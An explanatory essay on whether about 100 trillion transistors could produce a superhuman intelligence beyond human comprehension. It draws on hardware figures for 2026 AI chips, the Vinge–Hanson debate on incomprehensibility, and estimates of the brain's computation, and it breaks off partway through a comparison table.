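# Could 100 trillion transistors produce an intelligence beyond human comprehension?

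## What the question asks and how it could be answered

The question is whether about 100 trillion (10^14) transistors could be arranged into something more intelligent than any human and also impossible for humans to understand. A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Most writing on the idea is about when such a mind might arrive and what it would do to the world. The question here is narrower, because it concerns what a limited amount of hardware could produce.

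The 100 trillion is a round number, and no known calculation identifies it as the amount of hardware that intelligence requires. The British mathematician I. J. Good said at the start of the best-known early paper on the subject, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), that he would not refer to transistors. A single rack of Nvidia's 2026 AI chips already has 220 trillion transistors, by the company's own count in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026).

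### Transistors, gates and memory

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. It has three terminals, and the voltage on one of them decides whether current can pass between the other two. A few transistors wired together form a logic gate, a circuit whose output follows from its inputs by a fixed rule. The standard NAND gate uses four. Two of them, one after the other, connect the output to ground only when both inputs are on. The other two, side by side, connect the output to the power supply whenever either input is off. So the output is off when both inputs are on, and on in every other case. Engineers can build circuits for every other logical rule from copies of this gate, and then adders, multipliers and whole processors.

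The 10^14 transistors have to provide memory as well as logic. In ordinary computer memory, one transistor controls access to one capacitor, which stores a single bit (a 0 or a 1) as electric charge. The faster memory inside a processor usually takes six transistors per bit. So 10^14 transistors could make 12.5 terabytes of ordinary memory with none left for logic, 25 trillion NAND gates with none left for memory, or any mixture of the two.

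The number of transistors does not determine how fast a machine runs. The same circuit, run at a thousandth of the speed, takes a thousand times as long to give the same answers. Speed can matter a great deal in comparisons with brains. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* calculates that even if it took a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike, the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. This calculation does not address how many transistors the thinking would take. Someone short of transistors might instead accept slower thought. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought it possible, though far-fetched, to get a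 human-equivalent mind out of hardware weaker than a brain "if we were willing to give up speed".

The transistor count also leaves out storage outside the machine. Magnetic disks, tape and paper hold bits without any transistors, although flash drives use transistors as memory cells. A modest processor with an enormous disk can do work that the processor alone cannot. If the disk comes already filled, a few thousand transistors could look up brilliant answers in a vast prepared table, and the intelligence would be in the table rather than the transistors. A fair version of the question therefore has to fix the running time and the amount of outside storage, and that storage should start out blank.

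### How much better than human

Good's classic definition describes an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that beat everybody at physics, law and poetry but was mediocre at bridge would not qualify. A looser standard is more useful for most purposes. A machine is superhuman at a stated task if it does that task better than the best humans, and generally superhuman if this holds for nearly all intellectual tasks.

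A test of whether a machine is more intelligent than people has to leave room above the best human score. The research group AI Impacts (2022) points out that people can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can be superhuman at it. The group adds that people already get most of the value available when they choose lunch from a menu or write down a phone number.

The answer also depends on what kind of superiority is meant. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would involve something more, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what. As an illustration, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's experience would amount to one human insight. A weakly superhuman machine would be unlikely to be beyond human comprehension. Its thoughts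 would be the sort people have, so a patient reader could follow them if they were written out.

### What would prove it, and what would refute it

The claim is that at least one arrangement of at most 10^14 transistors is both superhuman and beyond human understanding. Producing one such machine would prove the claim, even if many other designs had failed, but disproving it would require ruling out every possible arrangement.

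A set of N transistors has 3N terminals, and each terminal attaches to one of at most 3N separate wires, give or take a few for power and input. That allows at most about (3N)^(3N) different circuits. For N = 10^14, this upper limit has roughly 4.3 quadrillion digits, while the number of particles in the observable universe has about 80. Checking every circuit is impractical, so a refutation would have to rule out all the designs at once, as a law of physics does for perpetual motion machines. No comparable law is known that would keep 10^14 transistors below human level.

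Even if such a machine were available to test, it would be harder to prove that humans cannot understand it than to prove that it is superhuman. Its test scores could show that it is superhuman, but the failure of all attempts so far to understand it would not prove that every possible attempt would fail.

The claim worth arguing about is that people could not grasp how the machine does what it does, even from the clearest layout and the best explanation anyone could give them. Being hard to follow is not enough, because engineers with transistors to spare could take a superhuman machine they understand perfectly well and rewire it into a tangle that gives the same outputs. The result would be superhuman and extremely hard to follow, but only because the wiring was made needlessly complicated.

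### The smallest sufficient number

The first half of the claim, the part about ability, reduces to a single unknown number. Fix a test that gives numerical scores, a running time, and an amount of blank outside storage. Treat the transistors as identical switches that change state in step with a common clock, and count the starting contents of the machine's memory as part of its arrangement. Every arrangement then has a definite score on the test (an average score, if chance plays a role). Now define:

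I*(N) = the best score that any arrangement of at most N transistors can reach.

Such a best score always exists, because N transistors allow only finitely many circuits and finitely many ways to fill their memories, and a finite list of scores has a largest entry. A best machine of N transistors therefore exists mathematically, even if nobody ever learns what it looks like.

As N grows, I*(N) can stay level or rise, but it cannot fall, because any arrangement that fits within N transistors also fits within N + 1 with the spare one left idle. I*(N) depends only on the best arrangement, so this holds even if one particular design, or large brains in general, work worse beyond a certain size. That could well be the case. Good (1962) suggested in a note in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might run into "insuperable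 problems of organisation", as businesses and countries do when they get too big, although he thought there were better explanations for why people are not much cleverer than they are.

Let h be the best score that any human has reached, and suppose that some finite machine with M transistors beats it. Then I*(M) is greater than h, so there is a smallest number of transistors, K, for which I*(K) is greater than h. At least one arrangement of n transistors beats h whenever n is K or more, and none does when n is smaller. Whether K is at most 10^14 remains open.

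The argument does not establish how big K is, and K depends on what was fixed at the start. Allowing more running time or blank storage can lower K but never raise it, since a machine may finish early and leave the extra storage empty. The reduction could be large because some computers are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation another computer can, given enough time and storage. Changing the threshold from "better than the best human" to Good's "far surpass" can raise K but not lower it.

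Good made two guesses that bear on this curve, though he had no measurements to base them on. In 1965 he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human attainments, they could make it ultraintelligent at double the cost. If cost is proportional to the number of transistors, K would then be at most about twice the number needed for an ordinary human level. In 1962 he thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling below the level of gifted humans. If it did have such a ceiling, no finite machine would pass and K would not exist.

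### Existing, finding and building

Even if K turns out to be below 10^14, that would not mean anybody could find the arrangement. The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt stressed this gap in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* (2015), "The Monster in the Library of Turing", his review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. His imaginary library contains every string of up to 10^20 characters from a 128-character alphabet, read as a computer program. Husfeldt accepts that the library contains a program far more intelligent than people, but he calls it a fallacy to conclude that a computer searching the library would eventually find it. The number of programs grows exponentially with their length, and geological ages would not be enough to search them.

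The mathematician Olle Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, agreed with Husfeldt about blind search but thought an intelligent program was more likely to be found by other means. He argued that the library must have some structure, because otherwise nobody could write useful programs, and people write them every day. Evolution searched a similar library, the set of possible DNA sequences, and reached the human brain by small steps. Programmers can copy that method and also use their own intelligence to make bigger jumps. Husfeldt granted that nature had followed some such path, but he thought nobody knew how to recognise it, and he called machine learning "an unlikely pathway". That guess now looks wrong, because companies use machine learning to make their most capable AI systems, but this doesn't affect his point about brute force.

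Husfeldt's library also includes programs far too long for a machine with 100 trillion transistors. At seven bits per character, 10^14 bits of memory would hold a program of about 14 trillion characters, and the longest programs in the library are millions of times longer. Someone could agree with him that the library contains the monster and still doubt that it would fit in that much memory.

Another question is whether anyone will build it. Vinge argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", using "Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over and drives progress. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Vinge's argument is about motives, and it holds only if a design can be found and somebody can pay for it. Good was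 more concerned about the money. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and doubted that even a small part of that would be raised "without first building the machine".

A working machine would settle all of these questions by showing that a suitable design exists and can be found. Decades of disappointing projects would provide some evidence about how hard the design is to find, but almost none about whether it exists.

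### Incomprehensible in what sense, and to whom

The idea that superhuman intelligence lies beyond human understanding owes much of its popularity to Vinge. In 1993 he wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Five years later the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later printed several of the comments under the same title.

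Bostrom's comment argued that superintelligence could arise without making the future unpredictable. He considered unpredictability a very strong claim, because it means that knowledge of the world after superintelligence is impossible, not just that people lack it today. He predicted that a superintelligence would probably start to colonise space in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light. He also argued that its makers would help shape its values, so anyone who knew those values could predict roughly what it would turn the world into. This second prediction depends on how well the makers control the values, and Bostrom acknowledged that they might make a serious mistake. He also conceded that people might never have an intuitive sense of what life in such a world is like. Posthumans could be as far beyond people in that respect as people are beyond goldfish, but much of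 their behaviour could still be predictable.

Vinge softened his position somewhat. Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and that he found it hard to object to the milder phrase "qualitatively less understandable". The exchange continued for two weeks on an email list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), where Vinge summarized his position in two points. The first was that superhuman intelligence looked like a plausible result of continued technical progress. The second was that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This second point is about what happens in the world once the machine is running, so someone could accept it in full and still expect engineers to understand the machine's circuits.

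"Beyond human comprehension" can mean several things. A machine is unpredictable if people cannot tell in advance what it will do. It is opaque if nobody has yet explained its inner workings, which can be true even of a machine that isn't clever. In 1962, Good had something like this in mind when he suggested that people would tend to say a machine had made a "judgement" if its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. A machine is incomprehensible in practice if humans cannot understand it with the time, memory and tools they have. It is incomprehensible in principle if they could not understand it even with unlimited time and writing materials.

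It is possible to understand a process without being able to predict its result, and to predict behavior without understanding it. People understand multiplication, for example, but nobody can say what the digits of the product of two fifty-digit numbers will be without doing the multiplication. The programmer Hal Finney pointed out in the 1998 exchange that butterflies avoid large animals, including humans. Some of those humans are trying to catch them, so the butterflies' crude model of people works to a limited extent, even though butterflies don't understand people. Finney expected that people might manage something similar with posthumans.

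The strongest claim, that such an intelligence would be incomprehensible in principle, gets its appeal from comparisons with animals. Vinge thought the coming change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. Hanson, commenting in the collection by Brin and colleagues, explains why this comparison may mislead. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have general languages and sciences of mind that already describe many possible kinds of mind. If Hanson is right, a cleverer machine may take longer to explain, but it would not be beyond people in the way that people are beyond goldfish. He asserted this more than he proved it, and the ability to think abstractly does not guarantee that an explanation will be short enough for anyone to get through.

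The answer also depends on whether "human comprehension" means what one person can understand or what people can understand together. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the email exchange, had heard people say that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He concluded that large companies were a kind of superintelligence, able to make things too complex for an individual mind to grasp. But engineers do understand the 747 collectively. One group understands the engines and another the wing, documents connect their work, and if a part fails, somebody can find out why. Hanson made the same point more generally, saying that individuals may have a limit on the complexity they can handle, while humanity as a whole does not. If the standard is one person's understanding, a spreadsheet program already counts as incomprehensible, even though it isn't intelligent.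 The more demanding question is whether an intelligence could be beyond the comprehension of people working together, with libraries, computers and as many years as they want.

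## A 100-trillion-transistor machine built from today's chips

The simplest way to build a machine with 100 trillion transistors is to buy existing AI chips and connect them. Engineers already do this with thousands of chips, so the machine needs no new invention, and its speed, power draw and rough price can be calculated from published figures.

### Processors alone

Most AI arithmetic runs on GPUs, processors originally designed for computer graphics that carry out thousands of multiplications at once. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, so 100 trillion transistors would be enough for 480 of them. Nvidia states that Blackwell's 2026 successor, Rubin, has 336 billion, which lowers the number to 297. AMD's competing MI455X, launched in July 2026, has 320 billion, so 100 trillion would be enough for 312.

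Chips do not get much bigger than this because the machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only about 800 square millimetres at a time, as Jacobs explains in *The microchip era may be ending*. Blackwell and Rubin each join two pieces of roughly that size. The chip company Cerebras avoids the limit by making a single processor from almost a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that other manufacturers cut into separate chips. A wafer that size always has defects, so Cerebras adds spare cores (small processors within the large one) and wiring, and routes signals around the faults. According to Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026), the newest model, the WSE-3 Turbo, has 4 trillion transistors on 46,225 square millimetres. A machine with 100 trillion transistors would need 25 of these wafers, a little over one square metre of silicon.

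### Counting the memory

The GPU counts so far leave out memory, which contains most of the transistors. A GPU keeps its data in stacks of memory chips next to the processor, and these use the ordinary design with one transistor per bit. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of this memory. According to Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*, it adds 2.5 trillion transistors, which is consistent with one per bit and is more than seven times as many as the processor has. A Rubin with its memory therefore has 2.8 trillion transistors, so 100 trillion transistors are enough for 35 Rubins instead of 297.

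Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA Blackwell GPU Architecture Official* that each Blackwell GPU has 192 gigabytes of memory, so the same correction cuts the number of Blackwells from 480 to 57. AMD's chip has 432 gigabytes, so the number of AMD chips falls from 312 to 26.

The number of Cerebras wafers stays at 25, because their memory is on the wafer and already counted in the 4 trillion transistors. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) lists 44 gigabytes per wafer. This is the faster kind of memory, and at six transistors per bit it uses about 2.1 trillion transistors, just over half the wafer's total. The 25 wafers hold only 1.1 terabytes, while the 35 Rubins hold 10, but each wafer can read its memory about 2,000 times as fast as a Rubin can.

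Nvidia does not always count the same things in its published transistor totals. SiliconANGLE reported 220 trillion transistors for a rack of 72 Rubins. The processors account for only 24 trillion of these, so the figure must include the memory stacks. Nvidia gives 1.2 quadrillion for a 40-rack installation with 1,152 Rubins. That many GPUs would fill 16 of the 72-GPU racks, which alone would have 3.5 quadrillion transistors at 220 trillion each, so Nvidia's total evidently leaves out the memory stacks.

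Neither total can include the 54 terabytes of memory that Nvidia's datasheet lists for the general-purpose processors in each rack, which would add some 430 trillion transistors. On the strictest count, which includes this memory, a rack has about 650 trillion transistors, and 10^14 are enough for only 11 Rubins with their share of everything else in the rack. A designer trying to get the most from 10^14 transistors would leave out most of this memory, so the 35-GPU machine, which fills about half a rack, is a reasonable standard version.

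### Speed, power and price

The usual measure of speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. The table gives each machine's peak speed, with the transistors in its attached memory counted toward the 100 trillion.

| Processor | Transistors, processor only | Number bought, processors only | Number bought, memory counted | Peak speed, memory counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
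| Nvidia Blackwell | 208 billion | 480 | 57 | 5.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s (4-bit) |
| Nvidia Rubin | 336 billion | 297 | 35 | 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s (4-bit) |
| AMD MI455X | 320 billion | 312 | 26 | 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP/s (4-bit) |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 4 trillion (with memory) | 25 | 25 | 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s (16-bit, sparse) |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others. The GPU figures are for four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values. That precision is enough for much of the work of running an AI model, but not for most science. With 16-bit numbers, the 35 Rubins reach about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, less than a tenth as much. The Cerebras figure is for 16-bit numbers but assumes sparse data, in which most of the numbers are zeros that the hardware can skip. All of these figures are peak speeds. Real programs run slower because processors spend part of their time waiting for data.

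The 35-GPU machine would draw about 110 kilowatts, roughly the average use of 90 American homes. This estimate is based on Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, which sizes the cooling at 227 kilowatts for each 72-GPU rack. The Blackwell version would draw about 95 kilowatts, based on the 120 kilowatts per rack given in TechRadar's *Megawatt-class AI server racks may well become the norm before 2030*. The 25 wafers would draw far more, about 1.35 megawatts, based on ServeTheHome's inference of about 54 kilowatts per wafer. The original WSE-3 draws about 27 kilowatts, and Cerebras (2026) says its new system can deliver twice as much power to the Turbo.

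Jacobs puts the price of a Blackwell at around $30,000, so 57 of them would cost about $1.7 million. The complete machine would cost more because it also needs networking, cooling, a power supply and space. Many universities and medium-sized companies could still afford it.

### Compared with the largest data centres

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, whose computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, was second at 946 megawatts. Its power capacity is easier to convert into a transistor count, because Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that it uses two versions of Blackwell, the B200 and the B300.

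At 120 kilowatts for every 72 chips, 946 megawatts would run about 570,000 Blackwells. The B300 draws more power than the B200, so 500,000 is a safer guess. Their processors would contain about 10^17 transistors, a thousand times the 100 trillion in question. Counting the transistors in each chip's 192 gigabytes of memory raises the ratio to nearly 9,000. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the site at $35.8 billion, or about $70,000 per chip if there are 500,000 chips. At that rate, the 57-chip machine would cost about $4 million, including its share of the building and power supply.

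Morales (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceXAI as a whole expects to be running about 1.44 million GPUs by the end of the year. If all of them were Blackwells, the processors alone would contain about 3,000 times the 100-trillion-transistor budget.

So a machine with 10^14 transistors is small by the standards of the companies that build the best AI. But these ratios are a poor guide to how much hardware a single intelligence needs, because a data centre uses its capacity to train new models and serve many users at once.

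### How well people understand the hardware

Humans can comprehend the circuits of such a machine. A WSE-3 Turbo has 4 trillion transistors and 900,000 cores, or about 4.4 million transistors per core, and more than half of those form plain memory cells. An engineer who understands one core and the network that connects it to its neighbours understands most of the wafer. Rubin is similar, with 224 copies of its main computing block. Design teams collectively understand both chips, as teams of engineers understand the Boeing 747.

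The 35 Rubins can hold about 8 × 10^13 bits in memory, and those bits determine whether the hardware calculates a payroll or runs an AI model. Since the memory's starting contents count as part of the arrangement, a machine can be opaque even if its circuits are perfectly well understood. If a machine like this is ever incomprehensible, the reason will almost certainly be its software.

### What physics allows

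If each of 10^14 transistors switched a billion times a second, the machine would perform 10^23 switching events per second. Physics sets a minimum energy for some of them. When the output of a NAND gate is on, for example, nobody can tell from the output which of three possible inputs produced it, so the gate has discarded information. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. If every switching event erased one bit, the machine would need at least

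10^23 per second × 2.9 × 10^-21 joules ≈ 290 watts,

about as much as a gaming graphics card. Charging a whole bit to every event is probably too much, since the four transistors of a NAND gate together discard only about 1.2 bits per operation when the inputs are random. Circuits that never erase anything could in principle use even less.

Real chips are nowhere near this limit. Twenty-five of the original WSE-3 wafers draw about 675 kilowatts, more than 2,000 times Landauer's minimum for 10^23 events a second. The true gap is wider, because most transistors in a real chip don't switch in a given billionth of a second. A rack of Rubins at full speed uses about 6 × 10^-14 joules for each four-bit operation. At Landauer's minimum, that is enough to erase some 22 million bits, yet multiplying two four-bit numbers and adding the result to a total takes only hundreds of gates. Much of the energy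 goes into moving data.

The 35-GPU machine would also fall far short of the 10^23 figure, because nearly nine-tenths of its transistors are in the memory stacks. A Rubin can read its memory at 22 terabytes per second, enough to go through all 288 gigabytes about 76 times a second. A typical memory transistor therefore switches something like a hundred times a second, rather than the billion times that the 10^23 figure assumes.

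Two other limits concern speed rather than heat. Quantum mechanics ties how fast a system can change state to its energy, and Hans Bremermann and later Seth Lloyd used this to calculate how fast any piece of matter could compute. Bremermann's limit is about 10^50 bits per second per kilogram, and Lloyd's is about 5 × 10^50 operations per second per kilogram. At Lloyd's rate, about a tenth of the mass of a proton could perform 10^23 operations per second. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) accepts that such limits exist but argues that they may be too far away to matter in practice. For a machine of 10^14 transistors, he is clearly right. These limits apply to the number of steps a machine can take and don't determine how much intelligence a given number of steps can produce.

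### Is intelligence proportional to transistors?

In *Limits of Superintelligence* (2016), the software engineer David Crawshaw wrote that machine intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors, or more accurately to the number of switching events. He argued that there had been no theoretical breakthrough in AI for decades, and that all the progress had come from the hard work of harnessing more transistors.

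The version based on transistor counts cannot be right as it stands, because a rack has the same number of transistors whether it is on or off. Crawshaw thought the count was a reasonable proxy for switching events, but in an AI machine a transistor in the processor may switch millions of times as often as one in the memory. Two machines with the same number of transistors can therefore do vastly different amounts of switching.

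The version with switching events is more plausible, and Cerebras has come close to testing it. The WSE-3 Turbo has the same 4 trillion transistors as the original WSE-3, but they switch about twice as fast, and its rated speed is twice as high. An AI model moved from the old wafer to the new one gives the same answers in half the time. Whether that makes it more intelligent depends on the test. Yampolskiy points out that most IQ tests are timed, so extra speed would raise the score. On an untimed test, it would make no difference unless the software used the extra steps to think for longer. Many current models can do this, and their answers often improve, but that doesn't show that intelligence is proportional to switching events, and nobody has a unit for measuring one machine as twice as intelligent as another.

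AI companies act on a weaker version of Crawshaw's idea. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, describes the industry's belief in "Scaling Laws", by which AI becomes more capable as it gets more data and computing power. This version is weaker because it requires only that more hardware helps when engineers know how to use it.

Crawshaw thought Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, had probably ended. He argued that the intelligence available per joule would then stay fixed, apart from some large constant factors from better software, and that progress would depend on industrial output. He still expected superintelligence, but in decades rather than years, and he pictured it as a huge facility on the dwarf planet Ceres with terawatts of solar panels. His standard was unusually demanding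 because he required a superintelligence to be able to expand itself without human help, which meant controlling its own mines and factories.

He was partly right about Moore's law. Tirumala and Wong (2024), presenting Blackwell for Nvidia, listed 21 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres for the company's 2017 Volta chip and 208 billion on more than 1,600 square millimetres for Blackwell. The count rose tenfold, but the area doubled, so density rose only about fivefold in seven years, doubling about every three years. Between Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024, density rose by only about a third.

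He was wrong about energy. The efficiency of AI supercomputers has improved by a factor of about 1.34 a year, according to a 2025 study that Heffernan cites in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. Ten years at that rate would be a 19-fold gain. Heffernan attributes the growth in GPU speed mainly to circuits specialised for AI arithmetic and to less precise numbers, rather than to denser transistors. TechSpot reports that one of Nvidia's Rubin boards, with two GPUs, has roughly 100 times the raw computing power of the company's older DGX-1 computer with Volta chips. Yet the two Rubin GPUs have only about four times as many transistors in total as the DGX-1's eight Voltas. Part of the hundredfold gain comes from using four-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, but much AI work runs well on four bits.

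Software improved even faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. A decade at that pace would cut it by a factor of about 30,000, which is hard to describe as a constant. But the study also partly supports Crawshaw, because it found that growth in computing power had contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms had.

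Crawshaw's prediction about industry has held up best. Satariano and colleagues, citing Epoch AI, put the world's stock of AI chips at about 20 million and expect it to double roughly every nine months. By Epoch AI's measure, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In the study of supercomputers that Heffernan cites, the performance of the leading machines grew about 2.5 times a year, split evenly between 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times as much performance from each. Crawshaw predicted the growth in the number of chips but ruled out most of the growth in performance per chip.

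Software gains matter most when the number of transistors is fixed. The 35-GPU machine would be far more capable running the best AI programs of 2026 than those of 2016, even though it would have the same number of transistors, switching about as often. The best possible score, I*(10^14), was the same in both years. Programmers have moved closer to it, but nobody knows how far away they still are.

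## The human brain as evidence of what bounded hardware can do

The brain offers another way to estimate K, the smallest number of transistors that can beat the best human score. A human brain is a finite physical object that weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so a finite amount of hardware is enough for human-level intelligence. If transistors can do whatever brain cells do to produce thought, a finite number of transistors is enough too.

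This argument gives no number, and it supports only the possibility of human-level intelligence. Going further requires another step, such as running the same thoughts faster or building something larger than a brain. The argument also assumes that transistors can do what brains do.

### Who rejects the premise

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith assumes that powerful enough computers could in principle perform any cognitive task that the brain can. He wrote the report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He says that most scientists share the assumption but names several people who don't.

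The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that the human mind cannot be a machine, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any consistent set of formal rules that can handle arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Lucas thought a human mathematician could see that the statement was true, and so could not be a machine following those rules. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument and concluded that the brain must use physics that no computer can reproduce. The usual reply is that the mathematician would have to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about the rules of their own mind.

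Hubert Dreyfus objected in 1972 that human skill rests on know-how rather than explicit rules. His objection was a serious problem for the hand-written AI programs of his time, but it applies much less to networks that learn from examples. Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel argued in 2015 that a digital machine cannot reproduce the brain's continuous electrical activity. But neurons are noisy, so an approximation might work just as well.

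If the brain turned out to be a quantum computer, an ordinary computer could still imitate it in principle. But it might need astronomically more steps, so 100 trillion transistors might not be enough in practice.

### Why a synapse is not a transistor

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, down a long fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where a spike releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire.

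The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. That figure comes from the brains of four men, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that a sample this small only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. A second team used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference. The number of synapses is much less certain, and Carlsmith puts it between 10^14 and 10^15.

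The lower figure happens to equal the transistor budget, but a synapse does much more than a transistor, which in a digital chip is either on or off. A synapse has an adjustable strength, which Bartol and colleagues, whom Carlsmith cites, estimated can hold at least 4.7 bits, enough for about 26 levels. This strength changes as the brain learns, and the effect of each spike rises and fades over some milliseconds.

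A chip needs several transistors to imitate a synapse even crudely. IBM's TrueNorth, a 2014 chip with circuits modelled on neurons, has 256 million synapses, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The chip has 5.4 billion transistors, or about 21 per synapse. At that rate, 10^14 transistors would make roughly 5 trillion synapses, which is 5% of the low estimate for a human brain.

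Transistors are far faster than synapses, however. Carlsmith thinks an average synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds, and a transistor can switch billions of times between spikes. One arithmetic circuit can therefore do the work of a great many synapses in turn, which is why most estimates count operations per second instead of parts.

### How much arithmetic a brain needs

Carlsmith's main method starts with the number of spikes arriving at synapses. The brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. In the simplest model, each spike adds the strength of the synapse to a running total in the receiving neuron, which takes one arithmetic operation. More realistic models need more operations. Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, estimated 40 for the rise and fall of the signal. At 1 to 100 operations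 per spike, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith found this range plausible. He thought 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%. He also warned that he was not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists had no consensus on the matter.

Several later works use similar numbers, partly because they borrow his. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses 10^15 directly. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from 10^15 and raises it about thirtyfold because the brain is efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17.

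*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher range, from 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18, but it assumes that every neuron fires at its physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. That is at least a thousand times the average rate Carlsmith uses.

Estimates of the computing power needed range much more widely for copying a brain faithfully than for matching its abilities. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements for a faithful copy "radically uncertain". They cite a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that gives figures from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail the copy has to include.

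### Why Dettmers's estimate is a million times higher

In a 2015 blog post, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers estimated that the brain performs at least about 10^21 FLOP/s. He thought counting spikes at synapses left out most of what neurons do. Dendrites, the branches that receive signals, can produce their own spikes, which change how neighbouring branches respond. Proteins inside the cell adjust the synapses, and the cell switches genes on and off to make the proteins it needs.

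Dettmers left the proteins and genes out of his calculation because they were too complicated. He modelled each neuron's dendrites as a small convolutional network, the kind of program that recognises objects in pictures. For a Purkinje cell, an especially complex neuron in the cerebellum, he used a filter with 50,000 entries.

He concluded that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computing. This is hard to reconcile with reports, cited by Carlsmith, that some people born without a cerebellum have only mild intellectual impairments or none, although others are severely affected. The cerebellum's computation may be important for movement but unnecessary for most of what people call intelligence.

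The brain's energy use is another problem for the estimate. At body temperature, Landauer's limit allows 20 watts to erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If the brain performed 10^21 operations a second, it could erase at most about six or seven bits per operation, so it would have to work close to the physical limit. Laughlin and colleagues, whom Carlsmith cites, estimated in 1998 that neurons use between 100,000 and 100 million times the minimum energy. This doesn't rule out Dettmers's number as the amount of computation needed to simulate a brain, because a physical process that uses little energy can take a lot of computation to simulate.

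But a simulation may take far more computation than the task requires. Carlsmith illustrates this with Nvidia's V100, a chip with about 20 billion transistors that runs at about a billion clock cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one operation per transistor per cycle, or 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so this estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Estimates of the brain's computation could be too high for the same reason, since nobody knows which of its details matter.

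Dettmers thought it arrogant to expect algorithms better than the brain's. He saw some truth in the comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without copying birds in detail, but asked how much of the brain's detail could be left out. Nobody can answer that from biology alone. His estimate is a useful warning that 10^15 might be much too low, but weak evidence that human-level intelligence needs 10^21.

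### What share of the budget this would take

With 16-bit numbers, the 35-GPU machine built from today's chips reaches about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The table compares this with the speed a computer might need to match one brain.

| Computation needed to match one brain | Share of the machine's arithmetic | Brains it could match at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 0.007% | 14,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 0.7% | 140 |
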